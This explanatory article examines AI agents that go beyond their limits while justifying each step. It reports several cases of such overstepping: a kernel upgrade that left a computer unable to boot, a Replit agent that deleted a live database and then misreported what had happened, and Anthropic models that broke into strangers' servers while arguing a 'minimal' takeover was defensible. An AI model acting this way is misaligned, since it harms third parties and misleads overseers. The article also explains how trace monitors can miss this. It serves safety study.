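# Self-justifying reasoning traces when AI agents exceed stated limits

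## What it means for a reasoning trace to justify going past a limit

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a text editor. Between tool calls, most current agents write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they note what the last command returned, compare options and choose the next action. Developers and safety researchers read traces to learn why an agent acted as it did. Developers also run monitors on traces, which are models or classifiers that flag or block anything that looks wrong.

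Agents sometimes exceed the limits set by users and developers without any sign of defiance in the trace. The agent describes each step as small, necessary or part of the job, but together the steps go well beyond what anyone asked for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both published traces of this kind. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether the justification led the agent to act or only covered for an action it was already heading toward. Correcting the facts should stop the agent in the first case, but may only produce a new justification in the second.

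### Limits, and five ways to stretch them

Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent this request: "Dates on the invoice page show the day and month in the wrong order. Please fix it. Edit only `invoice.py` and keep the changes minimal."

The restriction to one file is an exact limit, since anyone can check afterwards which files the agent changed. "Minimal" is vague. Changing three lines surely qualifies and rewriting the whole file surely does not, but reasonable people would disagree about much in between. The request also carries implied limits. The agent should not email customers about their corrected invoices, delete old records or log in with a colleague's password it happens to find. Nobody lists such things, because a request to fix a date format already rules them out. Together, these limits define the scope of the task, meaning the systems, files and actions it covers. AISI (2026)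 counts respect for such limits as part of alignment, by which it means whether a model reliably acts as intended.

Trouble tends to start when the agent can't complete the task within its limits. Suppose the wrong dates come from a shared helper in another file, `dates.py`. The agent can stop and report this, or it can continue and write down reasons for doing so. These reasons take a few recognisable forms. The lines in the table are invented, and the last column gives what would have to be true for each line to be a good reason.

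| Move | Invented line from a trace | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining the limit | "`dates.py` mainly serves the invoice page, so it counts as invoice code." | The programmer named one file but meant all the invoice code |
| Shrinking the unit judged | "This step only adds a setting. It doesn't change any records itself." | Whatever the setting makes possible also stays in scope |
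| Calling the step necessary | "The fix can't work until I upgrade the date library, so the upgrade is required." | No narrower fix exists, and the programmer would prefer the upgrade to an unfinished task |
| Presuming permission | "The database password is in the settings file, so I'm meant to use it." | Whoever left the password there intended it for this task |
| Declaring the effects unreal or harmless | "This is surely a test copy of the database, so overwriting it costs nothing." | It is a test copy |

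Any of these lines could be true in a given case, so a reader can't dismiss them without checking. An agent that judges each step separately can describe every step accurately and still reach a wrong conclusion, because the limit applies to the total of everything it has changed or touched since the original request. A step may be the only way to finish the task even though the user forbade it, in which case the agent should leave the task unfinished. An agent that presumes permission mistakes access for authorization. The claim that the effects are unreal is the easiest of the five to check, since it is a matter of fact, and also the most powerful, since it would make almost any action acceptable if it were true.

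### Rationalization, error, fair reading and open rule-breaking

An agent can exceed a limit and give a reason without rationalizing. If a live database is misleadingly named "staging-copy" and the agent overwrites it, that is an honest error, because the evidence pointed to a test system and most engineers would have read it the same way. If the same date mistake occurs in five functions of `invoice.py` and the agent corrects all five, the programmer may have wanted only one corrected, but the agent has fairly interpreted a vague instruction. An agent might also write that the instruction allows only `invoice.py` and that it will edit `dates.py` anyway. This open rule-breaking may be a more alarming attitude than rationalizing, but it is easy for a monitor to catch.

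Rationalization is reasoning shaped by the action it defends rather than by the evidence. The idea comes from the psychology of human judgement. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that people tend to arrive at the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications for them. If something similar holds for language models, vague and implied limits should lead to more rationalization than exact ones, because it is easier to construct a reasonable-sounding justification for exceeding them.

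Researchers define motivated reasoning in AI in different ways. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) follow Kunda closely and describe a reasoner who has an outcome in mind and works towards it, for instance by playing up the reasons in favour and playing down those against. Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for cases where a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe motivated reasoning as reasoning in which a model wrongly concludes that an approach is safe and acceptable, when a proper look at the evidence would not lead to that conclusion.

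Only this last definition requires the conclusion to be false. If an agent ignores every warning sign and overwrites a database that happens to be a test copy, Howe and Carroll could call its reasoning motivated, but it would not qualify under AISI's wording. None of the three definitions requires the model to know what it is doing, and none implies that it is lying. Words like "wants" need only mean that training or the preceding context tilts the model towards one outcome more strongly than the evidence warrants.

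### Why a trace is evidence and not a confession

A trace is faithful when it accurately reports the factors that produced the model's output. Researchers usually measure this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. If the hint makes the model switch to A, they check whether the trace mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had swayed it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a single-author preprint, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on how the traces are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. None of these figures transfers directly to an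 agent in the middle of a long task, but they show that models often leave out what influenced their answers, and that some do so far more than others.

An experiment on tool use is closer to the case of agents. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the internal numbers from which it computes each next word). The probe could predict whether the model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision. This flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often rationalized the flipped decision in its trace instead of resisting it. The researchers knew the true cause of the flipped decisions because they had supplied it.

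The reasoning a model has already written affects what it does next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. Over 396 such mismatched pairs, the model gave a probability between 0.598 and 0.673 to the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and between 0.129 and 0.165 to the action from the decision that supplied the prompt.

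*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform well, and can turn "performative" when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This suggests that reliability can vary within a single trace. The agent with the invoice bug needs to reason to locate the bug, but it doesn't need to in the same way to treat `dates.py` as in scope, so the passages about limits may well be less reliable than the debugging around them.

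Howe and Carroll add that a trace can faithfully record a model's reasoning and still mislead, if that reasoning is itself motivated. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, show what this might look like. They collected traces in which a hint had swayed the model without appearing in the text, and pasted increasingly long portions of them beneath the same question with no hint. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Across the traces, the word "Wait", a common sign that a model is about to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. *Thought Branches* calls this "nudged reasoning", and a reader who checks such a trace for a single false sentence may not find one.

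### Four tests

Reading a trace is not enough, so researchers experiment on recorded transcripts. Their basic method is resampling, in which they rerun the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing it. They need many runs because the same model continues differently each time. Macar and colleagues used this method on a fictional scenario in which a model blackmails someone, apparently to preserve itself. They took 20 such traces from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Removing statements that the model's survival came first made almost no difference to whether it blackmailed, so the motive a reader would have quoted from the trace apparently had little effect. Sentences that laid out the plan mattered more.

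Two other recurring techniques are prefills and edits to compaction summaries. A prefill is text that researchers place at the start of the model's reasoning, which the model continues as if it had written it. Compaction, a routine part of long agent runs, replaces an overlong transcript with a summary. Researchers can add a fact to that summary, and the model treats it as information from earlier in the run.

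Researchers can use these tools to run four tests on a suspicious justification, such as the agent's claim that the invoice database was surely a test copy, which it wrote before overwriting the database.

The simplest check is to show a fresh instance of the same model each piece of evidence (the server's address, the number of customer records) without the task history, and ask whether it points to a live system or a test system. If the fresh instance mostly answers "live" where the working agent wrote "test", the model was able to interpret the evidence, and something in the agent's context changed its interpretation. But the change may have been reasonable. If the agent's instructions describe the system as a test copy, it has information that the fresh instance lacks, and it would be odd for the agent to ignore it.

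A second test is to edit the record so that the database is more obviously live, then resample. If the agent now stops, its belief about the database mattered. If it writes that the database may be live but overwrites it anyway, the action did not depend on the stated reason. Researchers need to measure both the words and the action, because an agent that carries on may not have believed the edit. Anthropic also notes that edits and simulated tool responses never reproduce the original environment perfectly, and that a rerun starting late in a transcript inherits the earlier misbehaviour, which the model may just be continuing. Edits to the reasoning itself need particular care. Macar and colleagues found that single sentences written by hand or borrowed from other traces had effects close to zero, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point could cut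 blackmail by up to 100%. An agent's failure to stop after a handwritten doubt is therefore weak evidence that doubt is irrelevant.

Researchers can also check whether the errors favour one conclusion. Honest mistakes about the database should sometimes make it look more real than it is and sometimes less. If every bad inference favours carrying on, chance is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues apply this check by collecting justifications they judge clearly invalid and noting which conclusion each supports. A one-sided pattern can still be innocent, since an agent that starts out sincerely and strongly believing that it is in a test system will also err mostly in that direction. The check therefore works best together with the isolated evidence.

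The remaining test is to question the model mid-task. Researchers cut the transcript at some point, insert a message from a human ("Could this affect real customers?") and sample the reply. If the agent answers yes, but overwrites the database when the task resumes without the question, it knew that real customers could be affected. It may still have overlooked the limit, since only the question directed its attention there. The wording of the question also matters. Anthropic found that the model often responded differently to a general question about what was going on than to a pointed one about the real internet.

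Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the outputs in all four tests, and it is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

Tools that read a model's activations do not depend on what the model writes. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints and trained probes to separate answers that the hint had changed from answers that would have been the same without it. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as a small monitoring model, GPT-5 nano, that read the complete trace. After the reasoning, they did better. But the three models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and the probes were trained on thousands of questions for which the researchers knew the unhinted answer, which is not available for a one-off incident. Finding information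 in the activations also does not prove that the model acted on it. In two of the three models, probes identified the hinted option with high accuracy even when the model had not followed the hint.

Anthropic's own tools have other weaknesses. Its natural language autoencoders describe activations in a paragraph of text, but the descriptions can be made up. A second tool, the template lens, scores only how strongly an activation resembles those that typically come before a given word. For now, Anthropic puts the most trust in traces and answers to follow-up questions because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, although both depend on the model giving an accurate and honest account of why it acted.

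## Repair cascades: when fixing one change is the reason for the next

An agent can also exceed a limit when every reason it gives is true. In a repair cascade, the agent makes a small change that breaks something, and its repair breaks something else that also needs fixing. "I need to fix this" is accurate at nearly every step, but the agent's footprint, the total of what it has changed or touched, keeps growing.

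### How a three-line fix grows to 186 lines

In this hypothetical example, the programmer with the invoice problem again wants day and month swapped on the invoice page, but this time asks for minimal changes without naming a file. Changing three lines in `invoice.py` would make the swap on that page alone. The agent instead edits three lines in the shared helper, `dates.py`, because that file sets the order. The invoice page looks right, but the monthly sales report uses the same helper and stops working.

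| Step | What the agent changes | Why the step looks necessary | Lines | Total so far | Lines to undo instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date order in `dates.py` | The invoice page shows the wrong order | 3 | 3 | n/a |
| 2 | How the sales report reads dates | The report expects the old order | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | A script that converts saved reports | Last year's reports no longer open | 20 | 31 | 11 |
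| 4 | The nightly export to the accounting system | The export misreads the converted reports | 45 | 76 | 31 |
| 5 | The automated tests for the export | Most of them fail against the new export | 110 | 186 | 76 |

If each repair is the smallest edit that gets the program working again from its current state, the agent could truthfully write "minimal fix" every time and still end up with 62 times as many lines as the request needed. Someone who looked only at step 5 would see nothing odd, since programmers routinely rewrite tests after changing the code that the tests cover. A monitor that judges each action separately would also miss the problem.

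The programmer's request for minimal changes means minimal compared with the program as it was before the request, but the agent compares each edit with the broken program in front of it. The two comparisons agree at the first edit and differ more as the edits continue.

Repairs cause new damage mostly because the agent doesn't know everything that depends on the code it is editing. It may not see the damage straight away. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fails to correct a bug because its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools, doesn't show it all the error messages in the terminal. An agent in that position may make two or three more changes that depend on a broken one before it notices.

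### The arithmetic of a cascade

A simple model shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose that each change causes, on average, *m* further repairs. The first change leads to *m* repairs, those lead to *m*² more, and so on, so the expected number of changes is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*), as long as *m* is below 1.

With *m* = 0.5 the agent makes two changes on average, and with *m* = 0.9 it makes ten. If *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value. This model is called a branching process, and epidemiologists also use it for outbreaks, where *m* is the number of people each patient infects. When *m* is close to 1, a small increase greatly raises the total. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected number of changes from ten to twenty, although an observer would struggle to notice the difference in any single repair.

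An average can also hide rare long cascades. In the simplest version of the model, each change causes one repair with probability *m* and otherwise none. The chance that a cascade has at least five changes, as in the invoice example, is *m*⁴, which is about 6% for *m* = 0.5 and 66% for *m* = 0.9. At *m* = 0.5, half of all tasks end after the first change, so a user could work with such an agent for weeks and consider it careful before seeing a long cascade.

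So far the model counts changes and ignores their size. In the invoice example, each edit is roughly 2.5 times as long as the one before. If every repair is *r* times as large as the change that made it necessary, and the first change has *s* lines, the expected total is *s*/(1 − *mr*) lines, provided that *mr* is below 1. With *r* = 2.5, a three-line edit grows to an expected 12 lines at *m* = 0.3 and 30 lines at *m* = 0.36. At *m* = 0.4 the expected total is infinite, even though the expected number of changes is only 1.67. Counting an agent's repairs could therefore miss very large growth in the number of lines it changes.

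Real cascades end eventually because the codebase is finite, the agent has a budget, and someone eventually checks the work. *m* also isn't constant. It probably rises when the agent moves into code it hasn't read, and falls when good tests reveal damage immediately. It depends on both the agent and its surroundings, so the same model could have a higher *m* in a tangled project than in a tidy one.

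### Necessary for what?

No one can check whether a step is necessary without knowing what goal it is necessary for. Steps 2 to 5 are necessary to keep the program working after step 1, but not to show invoice dates in the right order. A reader can tell the difference by asking whether a step would still be needed if the agent had made none of its earlier changes. Step 2 would not be needed, because the sales report worked until the agent edited the helper.

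This doesn't make step 2 wrong. An agent that has broken the sales report shouldn't leave it broken, and the programmer would surely mind a broken report more than eight extra lines. But the agent can either repair forward, by adding a change that accommodates the earlier one, or undo the earlier change.

In the invoice example, undoing is always a smaller change than repairing forward. The agent could undo 3 lines or add 8 before step 2, and undo 76 or add 110 before step 5. Undoing also returns the program to a state that people have already used, whereas a forward repair produces one that nobody has tried. In the model, a clean undo causes close to zero further repairs. Most software projects use version control, which records every edit to the code, so an undo takes one or two commands. The agent could then add the three lines to `invoice.py` and finish with a footprint of three lines.

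A trace that never mentions reverting is therefore informative. An agent that writes only that the repair is "required" has left out the alternative that would make that claim false. If it had written "I could restore the helper, but the programmer probably wants the new order on every page", a reader could check its claim about what the programmer wants. The omission doesn't prove rationalization, because the agent may not have thought of reverting, or may have rejected the idea without writing this down.

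To check whether the agent overlooked the option of undoing its change, researchers could resample from the moment the sales report broke and add a line to the tool output noting that one command restores the previous version. If the agent then usually restores it, it had probably overlooked the option. If it keeps finding new reasons to make more repairs instead, rationalization becomes a better explanation. A cascade can also happen without rationalization, because an agent that attends only to the latest error message will behave in much the same way.

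Reverting doesn't always undo a change. Once the agent has run the script from step 3, restoring the old code leaves the reports in the new format. Getting the old reports back requires a saved copy or a second script to convert them. Deleted records and sent emails are harder to undo. With changes like these, the agent has to consider how it could reverse them before it acts. Reverting can also destroy other people's work if they have edited the same files in the meantime.

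### Requests that really do need wide changes

A large footprint is often legitimate. Renaming a function that 60 files use means editing 60 files, and upgrading a library can require changes wherever the program calls it. In the invoice example, too, many engineers would defend the edit to `dates.py`. If every page shows the wrong order, one correction at the source is better than a separate patch for each page, and the programmer may have mentioned invoices only because someone first noticed the mistake there. An agent that always changed the fewest lines possible would fill the program with local patches, and its users would have good reason to complain.

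Whether a change's breadth follows from the request therefore matters more than its size alone. An agent that renames a function can search for every use of it and list the 60 files before it edits the first. In a cascade, the agent usually learns that a file is involved when something in it breaks. The distinction isn't sharp, since ordinary engineering is full of surprises and no search finds every dependency. But an agent that runs into an unexpected dependency can stop and report everything affected so far. For example, it can say that the date fix has now affected the sales report and the saved reports, and ask whether to continue or go back. If the programmer agrees to a 186-line change, they have widened the scope, and the agent has not exceeded it.

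### Two cases without a reasoning trace

An early, much-cited incident happened in 2024 to Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* reproduces his X post describing it. Shlegeris had an agent that let Claude run commands and see their output. He didn't know his desktop computer's local address, so he asked the agent whether it could log in to the desktop over SSH, a standard way to control one machine from another. Then he walked away and forgot about it.

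When Shlegeris came back ten minutes later, the agent had found the desktop and logged in. That completed the request, but the agent had gone on to look at the system information and had decided to upgrade several programs, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When the upgrade was slow, it investigated why. The upgrade eventually succeeded, but the machine didn't have the new kernel, so the agent edited the configuration of the bootloader, which starts the operating system. Shlegeris was by then "amused enough to just let it continue". He reported that the computer no longer booted.

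Only the second half of this resembles a repair cascade. Nothing was broken when the agent started the upgrade, which nobody had requested. The bootloader edit, by contrast, solved a problem that the agent had created. A missing new kernel is a fault only if someone wants the new kernel, and Shlegeris hadn't asked for one. The agent could have left the old kernel in place and reported that it had logged in.

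The post describes what the agent did but includes hardly anything it wrote. "Got impatient" is Shlegeris's description of the agent's behaviour, not a line from its reasoning. He is also partly responsible for the outcome, since he noticed what the agent was doing and let it continue. Ezell and colleagues cite the case to show how much an agent's tools can matter in an incident, and they list access beyond what the task requires among the possible causes of failures. This agent only had to find an address and log in, so it did not need the ability to replace a kernel.

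In the Replit incident of July 2025, the agent gave much fuller reasons, but only afterwards. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform where users build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted data from his live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the running system. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the instructions ruled out any more changes "without explicit permission", and that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the agent's instruction file also required it to show every proposed change before making it. These limits were exact, so it is clear that the agent broke them, whatever its motives.

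The agent first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since his last login. It later admitted it had run a database command without his permission. 80 Level quotes it as saying that it "panicked" when it saw the empty database, and that it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, a tool that manages the database's structure, had reported no changes.

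Taken at face value, this account describes a small repair cascade, in which the agent saw damage, tried to repair it, and treated the emergency as a reason to break the freeze. But the account isn't very consistent, because if the database was already empty, the command that followed can't have emptied it. An earlier command might have deleted the data before the agent ran the one in the apology, but the published excerpts don't establish the order. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, but it remains unclear why the agent did it.

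The agent's statement that it "panicked" is poor evidence on this point, because it was answering a question that already contained the accusation. Lemkin had just asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. When he then asked for a score, the agent rated the event 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. A language model can write a remorseful explanation from the transcript as easily as a self-serving one, and the remorse doesn't make it more accurate. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

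The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune reports that he recovered the data anyway, and that he came to think the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation describes a rollback that covers database changes. Falsely saying that nothing can be undone does more harm than not mentioning the possibility, because it may persuade both the user and the agent that making further changes is the only option.

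Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Separate databases stop an early mistake from reaching data that other people depend on, and better rollbacks make changes easier to undo. Both should shorten cascades even if the agent's reasoning doesn't improve.

### An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks its own target

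Anthropic has published figures on the reasoning of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 during an incident in January 2026. The model was working on a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

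During the task, the model gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible to solve. The model recognised the problem and tried to abort with a command, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times over the rest of the session.

In between, the model looked for other permitted ways to reach the target and failed. It then explored its surroundings, found a route to the internet and got into an outside organisation's machine. A password stored there gave it administrator access. It collected further credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to access and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process.

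This is a cascade only in a loose sense, because in the later steps the model was looking for a substitute for the target it had lost, not repairing its first mistake. Still, the justification "I need another way to reach the flag" was true only because the model had cut off the intended way itself. Anthropic does not report whether the model tried to restore the old address. With the target unreachable, it may have had no means of doing so.

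Anthropic classified the model's thinking blocks, the passages of reasoning between its actions. In 87% of them, the model referred to its targets as part of the exercise. It never described the environment as simulated, so it seems to have believed the targets were real machines provided by the organisers. The model considered that a target might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of the blocks, all at one point in the transcript. At action 904, for example, it wrote that the machines were probably not part of its challenge and could be random cloud servers. By action 1271, it had noticed that all the machines in one network had started at the same time and concluded that this was likely a freshly deployed exercise. This was weak evidence because companies also often start groups of servers together.

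The model didn't question its authorization in any thinking block. When researchers later interrupted the transcript to ask whether it was authorized, it always said yes. In 79% of answers it said the machines had been built for the exercise, and in the other 21% it said they were real systems taking part by arrangement. It never said they most likely belonged to an unrelated organisation.

It is hard to say how much of this is rationalization. The model raised a doubt about whose machines these were and then settled on the convenient answer, which fits the pattern. But it made no argument about permission, and an agent that never considers whether it is allowed to do something has no need to justify doing it. Anthropic has so far made only a preliminary assessment of this incident and did not run the resampling experiments it ran on three others. Nobody has tested whether the model would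 have stopped if a tool output had shown that the machines belonged to strangers.

Anthropic considers this the least worrying of its four incidents, largely because the model tried to abort. That seems partly fair. An agent determined to get the flag by any means probably wouldn't have tried to quit eight times, and in reruns of another incident, a research model often gave up when it had a working exit. But the broken exit didn't force the model to enter someone else's server. It had concluded that the task was impossible and could have spent its remaining turns reporting this. Instead it treated being unable to stop as a reason to continue, and looking for a way to continue led it outside the exercise.

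### What it would take to measure cascades

Three incidents can't show how common cascades are. To estimate *m*, an analyst would have to record every change an agent makes over many tasks, mark which ones repair damage from its own earlier changes, and divide the number of repairs by the number of changes. The sample has to include the tasks that went well. Suppose that 90 out of 100 tasks end after one change and ten run to five changes each. That makes 140 changes, of which 40 are repairs, so *m* is about 0.29. An analyst who studied only the ten long runs would count 40 repairs among 50 changes and get 0.8. Collections of incidents have this bias because short, uneventful runs are rarely reported.

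The best-organised collection of this kind is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. It covers 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's reports on its models) and two from companies that shared them anonymously. A Claude model scored each incident for overreach and deception, and 25 of the 44 involved both. But METR selected the incidents from its own evaluations because they were interesting, so the catalogue can't show how often such incidents occur. METR also defines overreach by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope. That definition could exclude a cascade that ruined a system if the agent sincerely regarded every repair as part of the job.

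Comparing finished work with a reference solution avoids some of these problems. Researchers can count how many more lines an agent changed than the smallest known fix required, and they can rerun tests that passed before the agent started to see what it broke. These measurements can show that an agent over-edits, but not why. An agent that planned a rewrite from the start and one that ended up with a rewrite after four repairs may leave identical files. The finished files also don't show changes that the agent made and then undid.

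Telling these apart requires the step-by-step record, including the reasoning. According to Ezell and colleagues, incident databases usually lack it because reporting is voluntary and a chain of thought can contain sensitive information. They recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. For a suspected cascade, the most useful part of that record would be the steps just after the first breakage, which could show whether the agent considered going back while it was still easy.

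## A research model that called its use of outside systems minimal

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes an internal research prototype that lost its target through no fault of its own, unlike the early Claude Opus 4.6, which cut off its own target. The prototype then accessed other people's systems to replace the target, justifying this in its reasoning. It was roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't plan to release it.

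### From a dead target to a stranger's server

The model had to find a flag on target machines that it reached through a gateway. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but the target machines were online, so it could reach the whole internet through them. As in the Opus 4.6 case, nothing specified which systems were in scope.

For its first 471 actions, the model worked on the exercise as intended. The evaluation environment then automatically shut down the target machine, which had reached its 24-hour limit. The model noticed at action 486 and searched for the missing machine, which led it onto the public internet. It ran tests to check whether this internet was real and wrote about 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) on the question. By action 628 it had decided that the exercise was running inside a "HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet.

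Next it scanned the addresses around its old target, suspecting that one of them held the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account of the case, puts the number of systems scanned at roughly 9,000. The model assumed that the machines that responded were other competitors' targets, but they belonged to unrelated organisations. Using basic, well-known techniques, it tried to break into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Much later, at action 1238, it recognised a real company whose cloud account had nothing to do with the exercise, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

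### The argument for a minimal takeover

At one point the model considered taking over exposed cloud infrastructure to get further. Anthropic published the excerpt as a figure, and this account relies on its description of that figure, so the model's own words may differ. The model accepted that it could use the evaluation's supporting infrastructure only for its intended purpose. But it called taking over the exposed infrastructure a legitimate abuse that was part of the challenge environment. It added that the step was harmless and reversible, and that a careful, minimal and documented use was defensible because the alternative was no flag at all.

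Only one of these claims, that the infrastructure was part of the challenge, could have authorized the step. The others were unnecessary if that was true, because competitors don't have to be gentle with a machine the organisers set up for them to attack. If it was false, the others couldn't justify intruding on a stranger's server, however carefully the model did it.

The remaining words make the step sound acceptable without establishing whether it was permitted. "Exposed" describes how easy the infrastructure was to take over, and the model seems to have treated that ease as an invitation. "Reversible" may have been partly true, since an intruder can delete what it has created in a cloud account, but the owner may still have to pay for it and investigate. "Documented" would help the owner only if someone passed the record on. "Defensible" is a lower standard than "permitted", because it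 requires only that somebody can make a case for the action, not that the person in charge allows it. The model had just made such a case, much as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict.

"Minimal" depends on which options the model compared. Suppose it could stop, borrow one exposed account or break into twenty machines. Stopping is the smallest option because it touches nobody's systems, and borrowing one account is the smallest that might produce the flag. The model treated "no flag at all" as unacceptable, which ruled out stopping. It then compared its plan with larger intrusions, so the smallest remaining intrusion became the minimal choice. With its target gone, every remaining route to the flag may have led outside the exercise. The agent in the invoice example made a related mistake when it compared each repair with a program it had already broken.

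Competitors in a capture-the-flag exercise are supposed to be persistent, so a model that discounts giving up is partly doing its job. Someone unsure whether a system is in scope might also act cautiously. But a model that was certain everything was simulated would have no reason to care whether a step was reversible, so the language suggests that at this point this model thought the system might have a real owner.

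The activation descriptions from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders somewhat support this reading. They consistently indicate rationalization at one point in the transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. For the excerpt about exposed infrastructure, they mention a "euphemistic justification" and the creation of real cloud resources. This is weak evidence even if the tool didn't make anything up, because any accurate summary of a passage defending a takeover would mention justification.

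Even if this one step was small, the session as a whole involved scanning thousands of systems, downloading files and placing a remote-control script on a machine whose owner had no part in the exercise.

### How the model came to believe in a replica

The model's belief that it was in a sealed replica of the internet probably did more damage than its argument about minimal use, because it meant that any machine it reached could be part of the exercise. There was strong evidence against a replica. Service providers presented genuine security certificates, and at action 613 the model confirmed that the real certificate authority had signed them. A replica would normally have to set up its own authority because it wouldn't have the real one's private keys. But the model also found evidence for a replica: a well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies seemed to arrive too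 quickly. One took 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real connection through its proxy, although a nearby server can reply that quickly.

Anthropic classified how the model described each piece of evidence while deliberating. The model read 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, 38% as a sign of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the other 7%. A separate instance of the model, shown the same pieces one at a time, judged that 66% pointed to the real internet.

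Part of this gap is justified, since the working model's instructions ruled out internet access. But a strong initial belief should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent piece of evidence either halved or doubled those odds. The real internet would then become the more likely explanation once the evidence for it outnumbered the evidence for a simulation by seven pieces, because 2⁷ is 128. The main tests ran over about 30 actions. If each action had produced one piece of evidence, and two thirds had pointed to the real internet, the difference would have been about ten.

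This arithmetic did not apply to the replica theory, because a perfect copy of the internet would pass the same tests as the real one. When a result looked real, the model could conclude that the copy was good, and at action 635 it described its surroundings as a faithful replica. The better objection to the theory was that hardly anyone would copy the entire internet for a security exercise.

Anthropic replayed the deliberation many times, and the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays, so its original conclusion was typical. In another version of the experiment, researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that its environment was real. The model read this evidence correctly and didn't attack the targets in any run. But in every run it continued the task and began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

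This continued search is risky even for a model that usually judges well, because an agent that keeps looking until a system seems to be in scope will tend to stop at one it has misjudged. If the model mistook only 5% of real systems for simulated ones, and judged each independently, it would have a 64% chance of making at least one such mistake among 20 real systems.

### Why stopping was probably lucky

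In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged by how the incident ended. Of the three models in the incidents it then knew about, only the research model, the newest, had recognised a real target and stopped unprompted. Anthropic cautioned that three isolated cases proved little, and its later experiments justify that caution. Researchers resampled from the moment the model recognised the company and counted how often it de-escalated, or backed away from the attack, within ten turns.

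| Change at the moment of recognition | Runs in which the model de-escalated |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Fictitious company name or other clearly fake details | 0% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill stating that the situation is real | 100% |
| Prefill stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The real company name evidently made some difference, since the model never stopped without it, but the name alone was rarely enough. The model stopped reliably only when researchers wrote the conclusion into its reasoning. The neutral prefill also raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text may itself have had some effect, and 14% is the fairer baseline for the other two prefills.

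Handwritten sentences had almost no effect in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, so it is striking that a handwritten prefill works every time. This suggests that the model's belief about its target controlled what it did. It doesn't show that the model would have reached the right belief by itself, because the prefill supplied it.

How worrying the 5.5% is depends on whether the model's decisions to stop are independent of one another, which Anthropic couldn't determine. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, it would be more likely than not to stop within 130 actions, and would have about a 94% chance of stopping within 500. But the decisions may be closely linked, so that a model that has explained away the company's name once keeps explaining it away and could continue indefinitely.

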